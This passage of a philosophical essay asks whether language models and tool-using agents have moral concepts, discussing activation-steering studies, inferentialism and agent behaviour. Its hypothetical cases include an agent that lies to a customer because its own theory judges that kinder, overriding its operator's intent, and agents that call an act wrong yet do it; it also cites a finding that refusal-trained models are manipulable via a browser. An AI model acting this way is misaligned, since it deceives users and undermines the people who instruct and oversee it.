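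Differences in internal workings can change the transitions in at least two ways. One is by leaving out the states that the transitions are supposed to connect. A woman who hears about the surgeon's reference may conclude that it was misleading, then that it was wrong, and then that its author should write to the hospital. If she learns that the botched operations never happened, she gives up all three conclusions. In a table of stored answers, no answer depends on another. A role theory concerns steps from thought to thought, and the table contains only questions and replies. That would still be so if its makers added entries for what to print after every possible correction, even though its output might then match hers completely.

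A model may also divide the work of moral judgment among mechanisms that don't always agree. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts a model that relies on memorized facts with one that has found a compact circuit connecting them. It also reports that models use several different mechanisms in parallel, which sets them apart from human thinkers. Suppose one mechanism recalls the usual verdict on lying and another estimates a lie's effects. They may agree about every ordinary lie but conflict over a strange one. The strange lie then reveals a difference in role, which is the problem of untried cases again. If no case could reveal a difference in any transition, a role theorist would have no reason to care about the mechanisms.

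So it is worth looking inside a model for states that do some of the work of moral thoughts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They relied on a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and collected about 200 short scenarios for each. Their method had three main steps:

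1. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations (the numbers the layer computes) over the scenarios about care, and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios. After scaling, this gave a direction, v, for care. They did the same for the other concerns.
2. They checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern.
3. While the model answered a moral questionnaire, they replaced a layer's activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push, and measured how the answers changed.

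In Llama, each unit of α raised the score for care by about 0.24, but the score for authority by only 0.04. Yu and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions blends authority with its ordinary behaviour, leaving less of a separate direction. When they intervened on a few narrower features instead, the effect for authority rose to 0.23. These interventions did not noticeably lower the model's performance on a test of general knowledge.

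This is good evidence that the models' moral answers depend on structured internal states, which a bare table of replies would lack, but it isn't evidence that any of those states plays the role of "wrong". The directions separate one moral concern from another, or from mere convention, and a state could represent that a story is about suffering without representing any verdict on it. Fairness also forms a clear direction in Qwen but a weak one in Llama. A role theorist would want to know whether the two models also reason differently about fairness before saying that they have different concepts of it. The researchers measured answers to a questionnaire, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these states affects what a model does.

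### Inference without decision

A model trained on text can learn a lot about the practical role of moral words, such as that people usually avoid what they think is wrong. But learning about this role doesn't make the words play it for the model, just as a twin who studies our morality needn't become inclined to follow it.

A chat program whose usage matches ours could be like the imaginary community that applies "right" to the same acts as we do, but only to file reports on them. The program moves from "she read the messages" to "she did wrong", and then to "she owes her daughter an apology", but these are all steps between statements. If mastering a moral concept includes a tendency to decide in accordance with it, even a perfect match in statements doesn't cover that tendency.

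The gap isn't complete even for a program that only produces text, because refusing a request is an action. The program can refuse, for example, when the mother asks for help guessing her daughter's password. Whether that refusal belongs to the practical role of "wrong" depends on what produces it. If the program would refuse any request containing "password", even from someone locked out of her own account, its verdict that snooping is wrong plays no part in the refusal.

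### The case for usage

Some philosophers would reply that this asks for too much, because moral meaning is in the usage itself. In Pock and colleagues' theory of meaning, one experience picks out another, and a concept is a pattern of such relations. The concept of fairness, for example, consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness. A child acquires it slowly, by connecting the word with norms, effort, reward and complaints of "That's unfair!"

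For a model, tokens take the place of experiences. A model that captured all human text would nearly capture the whole pattern of relations in society, and Pock and colleagues conclude that models already grasp morality "in concept", even before developers train them towards particular values. They add that a body would be a hindrance because it would tie a model to one point of view, while a society's idea of fairness belongs to nobody in particular. Their case is most persuasive for concepts like fairness, since people work out what is fair largely by arguing, and much of that arguing is on record.

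Like any view that counts all of a concept's connections, this theory denies that we and the twins share a concept. It also doesn't address how people decide what to do. In an appendix, Pock and colleagues say that models have no causal capacities and don't give one context priority over others. But someone who has to divide an inheritance fairly can't act on everything that "fair" has ever meant. She has to settle on one division and carry it out. The theory describes something more like a historian's knowledge of moral opinion, which can be excellent even in a person who takes no moral view.

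Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, start from Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which explains meaning by the norms and inferences that connect what people say. They examine how models handle inference, the substitution of one expression for another, and anaphora, the use of words like "it" to refer back to something already mentioned. In "The surgeon hid the deaths, and it was wrong", a competent speaker knows what "it" refers to and can replace "the surgeon" with his name without affecting what follows. Brandom explains the content of thoughts by the norms of language and not the reverse, so on this view we needn't ask whether a model has intentions. This avoids Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main objection.

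Arai and Tsugawa find the norms partly in human ratings, and they propose a consensus theory of truth for language models. This is awkward for moral words, because if the raters agree that the surgeon's considerate but misleading reference was good, the theory seems to make the model's verdict true, although it looked like a mistake. An inferentialist could answer that the relevant consensus is the one people would reach after more discussion, but then the ratings would not contain the norm.

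Ryan Simonelli's *In Defense of Immodesty* (2026) defends the general approach by answering John McDowell's criticisms of immodest theories of meaning. An immodest theory tries to explain the concepts behind a language's most basic expressions, which a modest theory doesn't attempt. Inferentialism is immodest because it explains those concepts by the inferential rules that govern the expressions' use. This matters for machines because we can test a model against stated rules for using "wrong", whereas the bare claim that "wrong" expresses the concept of wrongness gives us nothing to look for.

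It also suggests that understanding doesn't require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Inferring "not permissible" from "wrong" needn't feel like anything. Guilt is a harder case, because it normally feels bad and is part of the practical role. But the twins' stronger guilt doesn't give them a different concept, and an inferentialist may say that guilt matters here only for what it leads people to do, such as confess, make amends and avoid repeating the act. In principle, a system without feelings could do all of this.

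Brandom's own requirements limit this defence. As *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, his theory requires someone who can give and ask for reasons, make commitments, and be held responsible. It concludes that people use language models within their linguistic practices but the models don't take part in them. Users do ask models for reasons and get them. But suppose a friend tells the mother that reading the messages would be wrong, and then reads his own daughter's. She can call him a hypocrite, and he has to defend himself or admit it. Apart from what it writes, a chat program has no conduct that could conflict with its advice.

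Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the appeal to conceptual roles altogether, along with the other substitutes for intentions. Their story about English*, in which the same texts have very different meanings, shows why relations among words may not be enough to fix what they mean. The story is less convincing for a moral word than for "water" if a word is moral because of its role in deciding and blaming. But that holds only if the texts are connected with real decisions, since in English* "decide" could mean "sneeze".

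### Systems that act through tools

The requirement that moral concepts be tied to motivation would once have easily excluded language models. But many now operate as agents, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe as models inside software that supports sustained reasoning, planning, memory and the use of tools. Such an agent can choose among possible actions, adjust its plan when something goes wrong, and pursue a goal without continuous guidance. It can open files, send messages and spend money, so it takes actions that its moral verdicts could guide.

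Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that attaching a language model to a robot's body doesn't give its words new powers of reference merely because another part of the machine moves. For that, the model's internal states must have been selected for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. Their subject is reference, but we can ask a similar question about motivation, namely whether a moral verdict affects what the agent does.

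Suppose the mother gives an agent access to a backup of her daughter's phone and asks it to find out whom the girl is meeting. It might proceed in any of these ways:

- It writes that reading the messages would be wrong, and opens them.
- It writes the same thing and tries to open them, but a separate filter blocks access to private messages.
- It leaves the messages closed and suggests that the mother talk to her daughter. If she had described a credible threat to the girl, it would have judged that reading them was permissible, and opened them.

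Only the last agent shows a link between verdict and decision. The filter gives the right result, but it would have blocked the messages whatever the verdict.

Even this tie might be the wrong kind. An agent might avoid what it calls "wrong" only because its instructions say "never do anything wrong", and would pursue it under the opposite instruction. Its verdicts would then help it do what someone has asked for, but wouldn't themselves count for or against an act. Similarly, a high price doesn't itself count in a bottle's favor for a wine drinker who prefers expensive bottles only because she thinks they taste better.

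We could test for this by removing the instruction, or by giving the agent a task that rewards it for acting against its verdict. The agent needn't pass every time, since people also do things they believe are wrong. But a few refusals in conversation would not establish a general disposition.

Published research gives little help here, judging by the survey that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, made of 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. They searched for work from 2020 to mid-2025 and recorded what each paper asked the models to do:

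| What the evaluation involved | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| A verdict on a case | 68 |
| A fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 52 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 33 |
| Interactive scenarios in which the model makes choices | 2 |
| Raw information from which the model must extract the moral details | 1 |

The survey of methods shows that most of the evidence for moral competence up to that point was evidence of matching usage. It can't show how models behave, and research on agents has grown since. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and say that in language models the first doesn't predict the second. They cite a 2024 paper by Kumar and colleagues whose title reports that models trained to refuse harmful requests are easy to manipulate once they operate a web browser. If a model refuses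 to do something in conversation but does it through a browser, its refusals in conversation are weak evidence of a practical role.

Some agents may therefore meet a thin version of the demand, in that a verdict sometimes changes what they do. It is less clear that their verdicts do so generally, or without an instruction to act on them. Regret and blame also take time, so an agent whose memory ends with each task can't later regret what it did or hold a grudge against a user who lied to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that today's agents lack the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and that future systems will have them only if someone deliberately builds them in. Those capacities would make an agent a person in John Rawls's political sense, which is much more than having a moral concept requires. Their view is therefore compatible with an agent that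 uses "wrong" with much of its practical role but isn't a person in that sense.

### Telling an agent to do what is right

People who instruct an agent may care less about which concepts it has than about how it acts. An agent can share their concepts and still act differently from how they want, or act as they want while using different concepts. Suppose an energy company gives an agent access to its accounts and the instruction "do what is right by the customer". A customer called Rosa asks whether the company has a cheaper plan. It has one that would save her £60 a year, but that plan charges for late payment, and Rosa pays late often enough that the charges would come to £140.

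Suppose first that the agent shares our concept of what is right. Its verdicts guide its decisions, it responds to blame, and it accepts the same formal inferences as we do. On its moral theory, the right way to treat someone is whatever leaves her best off. So it lies to Rosa, telling her that there is no cheaper plan, and this leaves her £80 a year better off. The manager who wrote the instruction is appalled, because she thinks that customers are entitled to a true answer.

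The agent understands the word "right", and by its own standards it has done what she asked. She disagrees with it as we disagree with the twins about the killing, so explaining what "right" means would not help. She needs to tell it which acts she wants, for instance by adding "Answer truthfully, even if the customer may then make a bad choice." The agent may still think that answering truthfully is wrong in such cases, and if its verdicts are really tied to its decisions, it would then have some tendency to disobey.

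Now suppose the agent has no moral concepts. It compares its draft replies with thousands that the company's staff have approved, labels the draft that matches them most closely "right by the customer", and sends it. Approved replies mention cheaper plans and warn about charges, so Rosa learns about the plan and what it would probably cost her. The manager gets the behaviour she wanted, even though the word "right" means nothing to the system.

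Her difficulty comes with unusual messages. Another customer writes at length about a meter reading and mentions in passing that she has moved out, her husband still opens the post at the old address, and she wants her bills sent to her new one. In the approved examples, staff confirm a change of address by writing to the old one. The agent does the same, so the husband learns where she lives. An agent with the concept could have missed the danger too, as several models missed morally relevant details in Kilov and colleagues' new scenarios. But if someone pointed out the danger before the letter went, that agent would have a reason to stop, whereas the matching agent would need another approved example.

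The manager can't find out which kind of agent she has by asking it what "right" means, since both kinds use the word the same way and will answer well. She can test the agent without knowing which kind it is, by writing some cases in which honesty conflicts with the customer's interests and others in which the important fact is buried in a complaint about a meter. She should then check the account records to see what the agent did, because its explanation may be excellent even when the letter has gone to the wrong house.
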